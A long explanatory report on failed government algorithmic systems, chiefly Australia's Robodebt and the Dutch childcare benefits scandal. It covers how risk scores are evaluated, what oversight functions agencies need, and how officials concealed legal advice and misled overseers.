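# Lessons from failed algorithmic systems in welfare and child protection agencies

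## What are these systems, and what does it take to oversee one?

Welfare agencies pay unemployment support, pensions, childcare subsidies and other benefits to people who meet legal conditions. Child protection agencies try to keep children safe from abuse and neglect, mostly by offering families help and, in serious cases, by asking a court to place a child elsewhere. Since the 2010s, both have used software for parts of this work. Some of the systems wronged large numbers of people, and others relied on untested claims. National inquiries followed Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against benefit recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority treated innocent parents as fraudsters. Two less widely known systems are a tool for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, a province of Argentina, and Alerta Niñez ("Child Alert"), a Chilean system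 that ranks children by risk.

The deploying agency is the public body that uses such a system on people. It is accountable for the result even when a company or university built the software.

### What the agencies decide, and why they automate

A welfare agency decides whether a claimant is eligible for a benefit and how much to pay. If the claimant later finds work, moves in with a partner or reports income late, the agency must decide whether it has paid too much and what the person owes back. It also has to choose which claims to check for fraud, because it never has the staff to check them all.

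Child protection offices have a similar sorting problem. Teachers, doctors, police officers and neighbours report worries about children, and the office must decide which reports to investigate. Some agencies also approach families whom nobody has reported and who have not asked for help. In Chile's pilot, for example, local offices gave psychosocial support to families whom Alerta Niñez had detected and who agreed to take part, according to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Monitoreo y Seguimiento Oferta Pública 2021*.

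Different mistakes in these decisions cause different harms. A wrong refusal of benefits can leave someone without money for rent, and a wrong overpayment finding puts a person who owes nothing in debt. A needless child protection visit is an intrusion that will frighten some families, but failing to make a necessary visit can leave a child in danger.

Agencies automate to handle large volumes of cases and to save money. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*, enforcement agencies around the world are automating in the hope of catching fraud. The Dutch tax authority wanted to find inaccurate or fraudulent applications early, and Robodebt entered the Australian budget as a savings measure. In child protection, the usual argument is about scarcity and timing. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021), a study of the Chilean case for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales,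 quotes the developers' view that putting the highest-risk families first is "an imperative that is both economic and ethical", since preventive services are expensive and places are few. Agencies are also drawn to consistency, because software treats like cases alike where two caseworkers might differ, but this also means that a mistake in the software affects everyone it applies to.

### Rules, scores and agents

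Rule-based automation applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. For example, a program might compare a claimant's declared income with the income in tax records and issue a debt notice whenever the gap exceeds a set amount.

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of some event. Usually a statistical model produces it. Developers take old records, mark the people to whom the event happened, and use an algorithm to find the combinations of characteristics that best distinguish those people from everyone else. They then apply the resulting formula to people whose outcomes are not yet known. A child protection office might, for example, receive a monthly list of local children in order of the estimated chance that a court will separate them from their families. Risk scores are older than this technique. In what Valderrama calls actuarial models,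 a social worker answers a standard set of questions about a family, and predefined criteria turn the answers into a score.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. For example, an agent asked to resolve a mismatch between wage records and a benefit claim could query the employer's records, write to the claimant, read the reply and change the payment, choosing each step based on the one before.

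A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, because the harm also depends on how the agency uses the output. Robodebt's central calculation could be done on a pocket calculator, yet the agency raised debts from it with little staff involvement. Chile's score came from a much more complex model, but it went to an office coordinator, whose team invited families to join a voluntary programme.

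### How to read a score's test results

Developers of risk scores report their results in a handful of statistics, and these can give very different impressions of the same system. Take an invented district with 1,000 children, 20 of whom a court will separate from their families within two years. The base rate, meaning the share of a population to whom the event happens, is 2%. A model scores all 1,000 children and the agency flags the 50 with the highest scores. Suppose the result is this:

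| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 35 children in the top row whom no court separates are false positives, meaning people the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, here 15 of 50, or 30%. The true positive rate is the share of people who experience the event whom the system had flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. A ministry's press office could cite the 75% and a family's lawyer the 30%, and both would be accurate.

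Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either. The system classifies 960 of the 1,000 children correctly, or 96%, but an agency that flagged nobody would reach 98%.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures the quality of the whole ranking, without any cut-off. Pairing each of the 20 children who will be separated with each of the 980 who will not gives 19,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the child who will be separated has the higher score. If that holds in 18,032 pairs, the AUC is 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with an AUC this high, seven in ten names on the list can be wrong.

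The low base rate causes most of this. Suppose the base rate in a district were 20%, and the model still caught 75% of the children who will be separated and wrongly flagged the same share of the rest (35 in 980, about 3.6%). Among 1,000 children, it would flag 150 correctly and about 29 wrongly. Precision would rise from 30% to 84%, but the AUC would stay the same. Serious harm to children and deliberate benefit fraud are both rare in the general population, so even a good model produces many false positives when searching for them.

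The agency can shift the balance by moving the cut-off. Flagging 100 children in the first district might catch 18 of the 20, which raises the true positive rate to 90% but lowers precision to 18%. The right cut-off depends on what happens to a flagged family, so it can't be chosen from statistics alone. An agency might defend 18% precision for offering free help, but it could not defend it for freezing a benefit.

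### Six functions of oversight

An agency has oversight capacity when it has the legal authority, skills, staff and information to find and correct a system's errors, and the power to stop the system. This report divides oversight into six functions: establishing legal authority, testing the system, reviewing individual cases, monitoring results, correcting wrong decisions, and stopping the system. The division is this report's own, and others are possible. Many of the 57 recommendations that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made to the Australian government fall under one of these functions and give concrete examples of the work.

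Establishing legal authority means finding out, before launch, whether the law allows the agency to do what the software will do. The commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in legislation to be lawful, and that any legal advice on that point go to ministers with the proposal. It also recommended that an agency that decides not to finalise draft advice record the decision and the reasons for it.

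Testing covers the rules, the data and the predictions. For a risk score, this includes measuring precision and the true positive rate on people whose records the developers did not use to build the model. Rule-based automation also needs testing, because a rule can be wrong for whole groups of people, such as those with irregular earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked agencies to document the assumptions and data behind their savings estimates so that the finance department could check them. It also asked agencies to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

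Human review is a staff member's check of the system's output, before or after it takes effect. A reviewer needs time, access to the person's file and permission to disagree, and even then, research is mixed on how well caseworkers catch errors. One of the commission's smaller recommendations was for such a check at Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, which keeps markers on the files of vulnerable recipients. Staff would speak to the recipient before removing a marker, and the agency would get rid of any feature that let markers expire automatically.

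A caseworker who looks at one file at a time may never notice that the same error appears in thousands of them. Monitoring results can reveal such a pattern by tracking how many decisions are overturned on appeal, which groups the system flags most often, and what frontline staff report. The commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

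Correcting a wrong decision includes redress, which means reversing the decision and repaying or compensating the person affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called for a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain-language notice that an agency uses automation, and a fair chance to dispute a debt before it goes to collection.

Stopping the system requires someone with the authority to suspend it, the information to know when, and another way of doing the work in the meantime. The commission's 57 recommendations cover this point least. They would have the agency hold off recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly provides otherwise, but that protects one person at a time. None specifies who may suspend a whole system, or on what evidence.

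Strength in one function does little to make up for weakness in another. A debt without a legal basis is unlawful no matter how well the agency tested its software, and a generous appeals process helps only the people who know they can appeal.

### The four cases

| Case | Country | Years | Type of system | What it decided | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015–2020 | Rule-based automation | Whether benefit recipients owed money, and how much | Ended; the government repaid debts |
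| Childcare benefits scandal | Netherlands | 2013–2020 (the risk model) | Risk score, alongside harsh recovery rules | Which applications staff checked for error or fraud | Model withdrawn; redress continues |
| Teenage pregnancy prediction | Argentina (Salta) | From 2017 | Risk score | Which girls officials should regard as at risk | Unclear |
| Alerta Niñez | Chile | Pilot from 2019 | Risk score | Which families local offices contacted first | A targeting instrument remains in law; its link to the pilot's score is probable |

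Chile's Alerta Niñez pilot began in March 2019, according to Valderrama. A children's rights law followed in 2022, and in February 2023 the government published a decree on an instrument for detecting children at risk, according to Defensoría de la Niñez's *Balance inicial a la implementación de las Oficinas Locales de la Niñez* (2025), a review by the country's children's ombudsman. A resolution of March 2026, the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026), lists that instrument among the five components of the national child protection information system. The resolution never mentions Alerta Niñez, but the same undersecretariat developed the instrument and ran the pilot's score. The resolution also lets officials process children's data for targeting before a child has any contact with a local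 office, as in the pilot. The instrument is therefore probably a continuation of the pilot, though the resolution does not show whether the statistical model is the same.

### What failed cases can and cannot teach

Most of these cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the systems in use, including those that work unnoticed and those whose harms go undiscovered. Governments often cannot supply that count. In September 2025, Chile's transparency council examined what the public could learn about automated and semi-automated systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services, and warned of gaps, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

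Looking only at scandals also misses the cases where someone used their power to stop a system earlier. CHRGJ's *Risk Scoring Children in Chile* (2022), a critique from a human rights centre at New York University, mentions several. A British local authority abandoned a family profiling system that had not brought the expected benefits, the child welfare agency in Illinois dropped a tool that had missed children who later died, and a New Zealand minister blocked a predictive model on ethical grounds before it went into use.

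A close study of a failure can trace how a particular error got past each person who might have caught it, but showing which safeguards prevent failures requires comparison with systems that did not fail. Missing monitoring may explain why one agency's system failed, for example, but other agencies may also lack monitoring and have had no disaster.

Whether Chile's system failed is disputed. CHRGJ argues that the score equates poverty with risk, since it draws on records of families who use public programmes and largely misses wealthier ones. The developers conceded that the model was less able to find high-risk children in better-off homes. Valderrama reports that they considered this less worrying than it would be in a punitive system, because a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. They had delivered a prototype, according to CSDA's *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk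 Model (Proof of Concept)*, the project page of the Auckland research centre that helped build it. The government expanded the programme around it, and the Defensoría de la Niñez reports that local children's offices covered 276 communes and about 3.6 million children by the end of 2024. That growth is weak evidence that the score works, since Robodebt also ran for years before the Australian government abandoned it.

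## Why did no check stop Robodebt?

Robodebt ran from 2015 until November 2019. In those years government lawyers, tribunal members, the national ombudsman, a consulting firm and a private law firm all had a chance to find its central flaw, and several did. The government gave up the scheme only after two people with debts challenged it in the Federal Court.

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, built and deployed the system. The Department of Social Services looked after benefits policy and the legislation behind it.

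### How averaging produced a debt

Australian employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker over the year. Benefit recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, because the Social Security Act ties each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's actual income. Robodebt compared the two records.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Human Services wrote to people whose records did not match and asked them to explain the gap online. Some people did not reply or could not document an explanation, and others agreed that the employer's total was right. In all these cases the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department added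 a 10% penalty and recovered the money from current benefits, tax refunds or through debt collectors.

For example, a single adult without children might have earned $26,000 between July and December 2012, lost the job, and claimed Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, for the last 13 fortnights of the financial year. The claimant would have truthfully reported no income. The employer would have told the tax office only that it had paid $26,000 in 2012–13, because it did not have to give exact dates.

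| Per fortnight | July–December (working) | January–June (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | About $495 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | About $495 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $0 |

Under that year's income test, a Newstart recipient could earn $62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Each dollar between $62 and $250 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above $250 reduced it by 60 cents. An income of $1,000 a fortnight therefore reduced it by $544 ($94 plus $450), which is more than the whole benefit. The false debt is all 13 payments, about $6,400, and the penalty adds about $640. If the same person had earned $13,000, averaging would have attributed $500 to each fortnight, and the false debt would have been $3,172 (13 times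 $244).

Averaging also understated this person's income in the half of the year they worked, but that didn't help them because they had no benefit to recalculate for those months. Students were especially exposed to the same error. An expert who wrote a report for the royal commission explained in Austaxpolicy that the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, so a graduate's last months on benefit and first months on a salary can fall in the same tax year.

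All of this was rule-based automation and used no risk score. The software treated people who had hidden income the same way as people who had moved house and never received the letter.

### A reason to look became proof of a debt

The department used both data matching and averaging before Robodebt. For years, it had used mismatches with tax records to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review, starting with those most likely to show a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income.

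Such an officer would have cleared the claimant in the example by asking the employer for the dates of the job. Robodebt removed that step. It treated the employer's annual total as evidence of a debt unless the recipient disproved it, even for periods up to five years earlier. Centrelink had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

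The department's savings estimates depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The department had once reviewed 20,000 files a year. Officials proposed 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years at that pace. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

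In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected most of the rest to end up with debts based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, it had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The department did not warn people in its letters that confirming an employer's total could create a debt, and it did not explain the calculation in its debt notices.

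According to the most recent court figures, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### Legal advice that did not reach Cabinet

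In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, because the law required actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser in the department said that debts calculated this way might be wrong. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 recorded the department's view that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and asked the two departments to work on the necessary changes.

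By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging or any legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was needed. It included the sentence "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

Much of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the royal commission, covers what happened between those dates. On 26 February, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Human Services that it could not change how income was calculated without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell knew averaging would remain central and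 intentionally misled the officials.

The lawyers had identified the problem correctly, but their department dropped its objection because it believed the plan had changed. The costings could have exposed the deception, because they were still based on the software averaging income automatically whenever someone failed to respond. Withnell agreed under questioning that the cost of the scheme would rise very significantly without automatic averaging.

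The two commissions disagree about whether the minister should have noticed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison understood that the proposal still relied on averaging and had read that this needed legislation, so he should have asked why the legal problem had disappeared. In its view, Wilson would have answered that Human Services had dropped averaging, and Morrison would have known that this was wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that his department would have told him it now understood how the scheme complied with the law, and that he could reasonably have accepted this. It also stressed his workload, since this was one of 51 proposals in a single portfolio submission and ministers on the committee worked mainly from finance department summaries. If this describes Cabinet accurately, ministers are a weak check on false statements about legality because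 they have little time to compare proposals with earlier briefings.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

People with debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed the tribunal, counted 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt, in a speech titled *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. In about 114 others, tribunal members accepted it. The department thus lost on this point about four times out of five, but the 431 decisions were only about one for every thousand people with a debt.

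Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the clearest rulings in March 2017. Carney put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of the questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

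The department's lawyers found no error to appeal against. An appeal would also have risked publicity, because the tribunal usually published its second-level decisions but never its first-level ones. In May 2018, one official advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". So the department followed each ruling only for the person concerned, by looking for other evidence of their income, and kept averaging everyone else's. It justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

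The law required the secretary of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but according to the royal commission, nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that Robodebts were unenforceable.

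### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the national government and can also open inquiries on its own initiative. It received 331 complaints about Robodebts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. That was few compared with the 99,404 people who had averaged debts by late January, but the press was also reporting many cases, and the office began an investigation in January. Human Services paused the online system that month to fix some of its faults.

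This was probably the best chance to stop Robodebt early. The system was on hold, critics had publicly questioned its legality, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had already written to the minister explaining how averaging produced false debts.

The Ombudsman's staff asked whether Robodebt was legal. Social Services sent them a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who considered averaging acceptable "as a last resort" when a person had not provided information, but cited no statute or case. The department at first held back the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for it, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since removed the need for legislation by changing the process to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always included that opportunity.

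The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to. According to the Commission, she had accepted the scheme in 2015 after being assured that it would not use averaging, and later discovered that it did. A truthful answer in 2017 would have revealed both the broken assurance and her failure to check that it was kept, which helps explain her conduct.

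*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) set out the Ombudsman's findings in April 2017. Glenn criticised the system's usability, transparency, planning and testing, but concluded that its business rules reflected the legislation and that it "is capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). On the royal commission's evidence, that accuracy was relative to the information available. The software did the arithmetic correctly, but it was not the calculation the law required. The commission's evidence also indicates that Human Services staff had considerable input into Glenn's report.

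The online system then resumed. The investigation could have ended the scheme, but ministers and officials cited its report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which made the scheme harder to challenge. The Ombudsman's office raised the legal issue again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the issue out of its follow-up. In that follow-up, the office reported "significant progress" on its eight earlier recommendations, which concerned usability, transparency and fairness (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

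### An unfinished report, a draft opinion and two court cases

In 2017, Human Services hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help with the scheme's operational problems. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never received it. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports that witnesses told the royal commission a review commissioned that year had found "a lot of flaws" before it was discontinued. The royal commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, had told a PwC employee not to provide the written report, although it was largely complete and the department went on to pay the full fee.

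The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct. It had asked PwC for any record of an instruction to leave the report unfinished, and the eight documents the firm produced contained none. Regardless of who made that decision, the department could commission and pay for a review without getting a report that an outsider could request.

In mid-2018, a tribunal ruling and an article by Carney prompted the Department of Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the law did not permit the department to work out benefits by averaging tax data. The department did not ask for a final version or act on the draft, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

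The two Federal Court cases, Masterton and Amato, began in 2019. In March, lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor's office advised Human Services that averaging could not establish a debt for someone like Masterton, whose income had varied from fortnight to fortnight. The department chose to recalculate her debt to nil on other evidence, hoping to end the case, rather than defend its method before a judge. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, for an opinion.

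In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the exact period. In-house lawyers had given similar advice almost five years earlier, but the departments could not easily ignore the Solicitor-General, and a court case, Amato, was already under way. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. It also settled Amato and accepted a court declaration that averaged data could not establish a debt.

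### Refunds and settlements

A class action began on the day of that announcement. The Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose the claim for unjust enrichment, and in May 2020 the government said it would refund everything it had collected through averaging and cancel what people still owed. It settled the class action that November without admitting liability.

The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2021, for a class of 648,000 people that included some whose debts were not based on averaging. The $1.2 billion in the headline of The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) was mostly refunds and cancelled debts. The additional compensation was about $112 million, or less than $300 each if shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid.

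The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two class members sought to appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. This led to a second agreement in September 2025, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, made up of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

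People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750 without providing evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 available for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

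About 125,000 people have registered, SBS reported. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from specified rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), which AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* identified as tax and benefit income tests. The remaining dispute is over the $35 million of the compensation that the judge awarded to the company that funded the appeal. The company took the matter to the appeals court in August, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the administrators expect to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, so some people will have waited more than a decade since their first letter.

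### The 2026 corruption findings

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six referrals. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner took over the case. In its March 2026 report, the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four: Campbell, Morrison, Catherine Halbert of Social Services and Annette Musolino, the chief counsel at Human Services.

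The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions from its hearings are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Clearing the other four did not mean approving of their work. The commission agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme, but said that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption under the law.

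The commission attributed Withnell's conduct largely to the organisation around him. His branch was ignorant of social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers. The timetable was unrealistic, and a superior put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver. The commission thought that Withnell, worn down by that pressure, had probably given up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life".

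Despite these observations, the commission made no recommendations, because it considered earlier changes sufficient to prevent the same kind of misconduct. The royal commission had recommended these changes to the budget process and to the way departments respond to the Ombudsman, and the prime minister's department told the commission in February 2026 that the government had implemented them.

The Royal Commission described the most effective safeguard as requiring a written opinion from a competent independent lawyer before any budget measure of this kind went to Cabinet's budget committee. Its recommendations on the budget process are weaker. They require a department to disclose the legal advice it has, and whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with it, but not to seek advice in the first place. In 2015, these rules would probably have required the department to disclose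 the 2014 opinion, but a department that never asked its lawyers could comply with a single sentence saying that no new law was needed.

### Overseeing an agency that controls the evidence

Officials' lies only partly explain the Ombudsman's failure. The office eventually had both legal opinions, which contradicted each other, and the royal commission found the department's explanation unconvincing on its face. The Ombudsman still decided not to question the scheme's legal authority in its report.

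Carney had even less cooperation from Human Services and reached the right answer a month before Glenn published. The Act was public and the method of calculation was known, so an outsider could answer the central legal question without the departments' help. Carney also expected the department to prove the debt, and when it offered only an average, he set the debt aside. An ombudsman can't cancel debts as a tribunal can, but it can also expect proof from an agency and report that the agency has failed to show a legal basis for its system. The Ombudsman's inquiry in effect gave the departments the benefit of the doubt, even though Robodebt made recipients disprove their debts.

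Investigators could also have obtained some of the evidence from people outside the departments. They could have taken a sample of the 331 complaints, collected payslips or bank records, and recalculated each debt fortnight by fortnight. They could also have insisted on seeing the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which Social Services withheld. Those instructions would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the same scheme, which would have disproved the claim that the process had been revised.

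The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended a log of all communications during an investigation. The duty may do little against deliberate deception, since knowingly giving false information to a government body was already a crime in 2017. The log seems more useful, because investigators could later use it to compare what officials said with what they knew.

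Sharing information between overseers would have helped too. Tribunal members knew that averaging repeatedly proved inadequate as evidence, but they could correct only the case before them. The Ombudsman could address the whole system but accepted that its rules were lawful. The Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitored Australia's administrative law system, might have connected the two, but the government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

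The bill that Kyrou described re-established the council. It also required a new tribunal to publish significant rulings and report systemic problems to ministers, and allowed the tribunal to compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou believed that with these powers the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. Human Services had tried much the same thing in court when it reduced Masterton's debt to nil.

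## How did the Dutch tax authority come to treat innocent parents as fraudsters?

While Robodebt rested on a single unlawful calculation, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had four parts: a strict reading of benefits law, group investigations of childcare agencies, a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and a statistical model that picked claims for checking. The model did discriminate, but parents could lose their whole benefit without ever receiving a high score from it. Accounts of the scandal often obscure this by merging the four parts into one story about a discriminatory algorithm.

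Dutch parents pay a daycare provider, and the state reimburses up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. A benefits office inside the tax authority pays it in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much must repay the difference.

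A criminal group exploited this arrangement by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. A case summary from the University of Antwerp puts the loss at about €10 million. The political reaction was out of proportion to the loss. In 2013 the government gave the tax authority a bigger budget on condition that it reduce fraud, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. Amnesty International adds that the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new methods, a requirement that rewarded staff for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was correct.

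The University of Antwerp estimates that the office unlawfully reclaimed all the childcare benefit it had paid to about 35,000 parents, at an average of €27,500 to €30,000 each. The total was roughly €1 billion. The average per parent was about ten times the average Robodebt per person. Some parents had to sell their homes, and some died by suicide.

### A small error could cost the whole benefit

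The benefits office read the law as all or nothing. According to Amnesty International, it stopped payments and took back everything it had paid if the daycare contract was missing a signature, or if parents paid their own share late or not in full.

In a hypothetical case, a family's daycare costs €14,600 a year. The state pays €14,000, and the family pays only €400 of the remaining €600. A proportionate correction would cost the family €200, but under the strict reading it would have to repay all €14,000. Low-income families received the largest benefits, so they also faced the largest debts.

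Unlike people who appealed a Robodebt, Dutch parents did not have a good chance of winning. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law several times. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, later described these rulings as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

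The courts' support does not excuse the benefits office. A government advisory committee concluded that the office had deliberately pushed enforcement to its limits and beyond.

### Suspicion of whole groups

In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to find people who organised fraud for others. The team mostly investigated childcare agencies, but its investigations could extend to the parents who used them. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the tax authority's treatment of 232 families had been disproportionately harsh.

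Staff also treated shared nationality or family ties as a sign that parents might be acting together, so they looked up the nationalities of those under investigation. In one case, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the office investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

The main source on these practices is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. It includes a July 2013 form in which the office asked for a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities so that it could spot a sudden rise in claims from one group. The regulator could not establish how often anyone ran this query. The employee responsible had deleted the queries, citing data protection rules.

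People made all these choices by hand. An official picked the nationality, wrote the query and decided whom to investigate.

### The blacklist and the monitoring list

The tax authority recorded suspicions about people in a database called FSV, short for "fraud signalling facility" in Dutch. According to DutchNews (2021), it held about 270,000 names, including those of minors, and ran from 2013 until the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed it in 2020. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough to put someone on the list, and that nobody could get off it. The regulator found that the authority had no legal basis for the database, according to MyNorthwest's *Dutch watchdog slams tax office fraud list as privacy breach*.

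The tax authority hired PwC, which also worked on Robodebt, to trace what happened to the 9,084 people whom the benefits office had entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. PwC read 450 files and extrapolated to the rest in *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021). About 70% of the entries began with a suspicion of fraud. Another 20% were requests for information, and some of these came from parents who had asked a question, objected to a decision or reported that someone had stolen their identity. PwC could not find the origin of the remaining 10%.

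Staff concluded that 64% of the 9,084 had received money they were not entitled to. This figure is not a fraud rate, because it counts parents who reported a change in income too late together with criminals. In about two-thirds of these cases, staff left no written report of their reasoning. Where a report did exist, a second reader had often reduced the original finding in the parent's favour, so some of the debts in the cases without reports were probably too high.

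About half of the 9,084 also went on a monitoring list, often on the day of their FSV entry. Officials then checked every new claim or change by hand. People stayed on this list for 4.8 years on average. Staff had cleared about 1,200 of the 9,084, but kept monitoring roughly 400 of them. About 500 of the roughly 2,300 people who sent in evidence never got a reply.

About 4,500 employees could read FSV in its early years, and each division interpreted the entries in its own way. Staff had manuals but no training, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

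### What the risk classification model did

The model scored claims for childcare and rent benefits by risk. The office used it from April 2013 to November 2019 and formally shut it down in July 2020 because it did not comply with EU data protection law. The fullest account of its effects is in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), a letter from the state secretary for finance.

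According to an earlier ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), data analysts and enforcement staff first proposed indicators based on their experience. The model then used past claims marked correct or incorrect to derive a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator. Every month the office ran new claims and changes through the scorecard and ranked them from 0 to 1. Staff regularly added new examples, and the model recalculated its weights.

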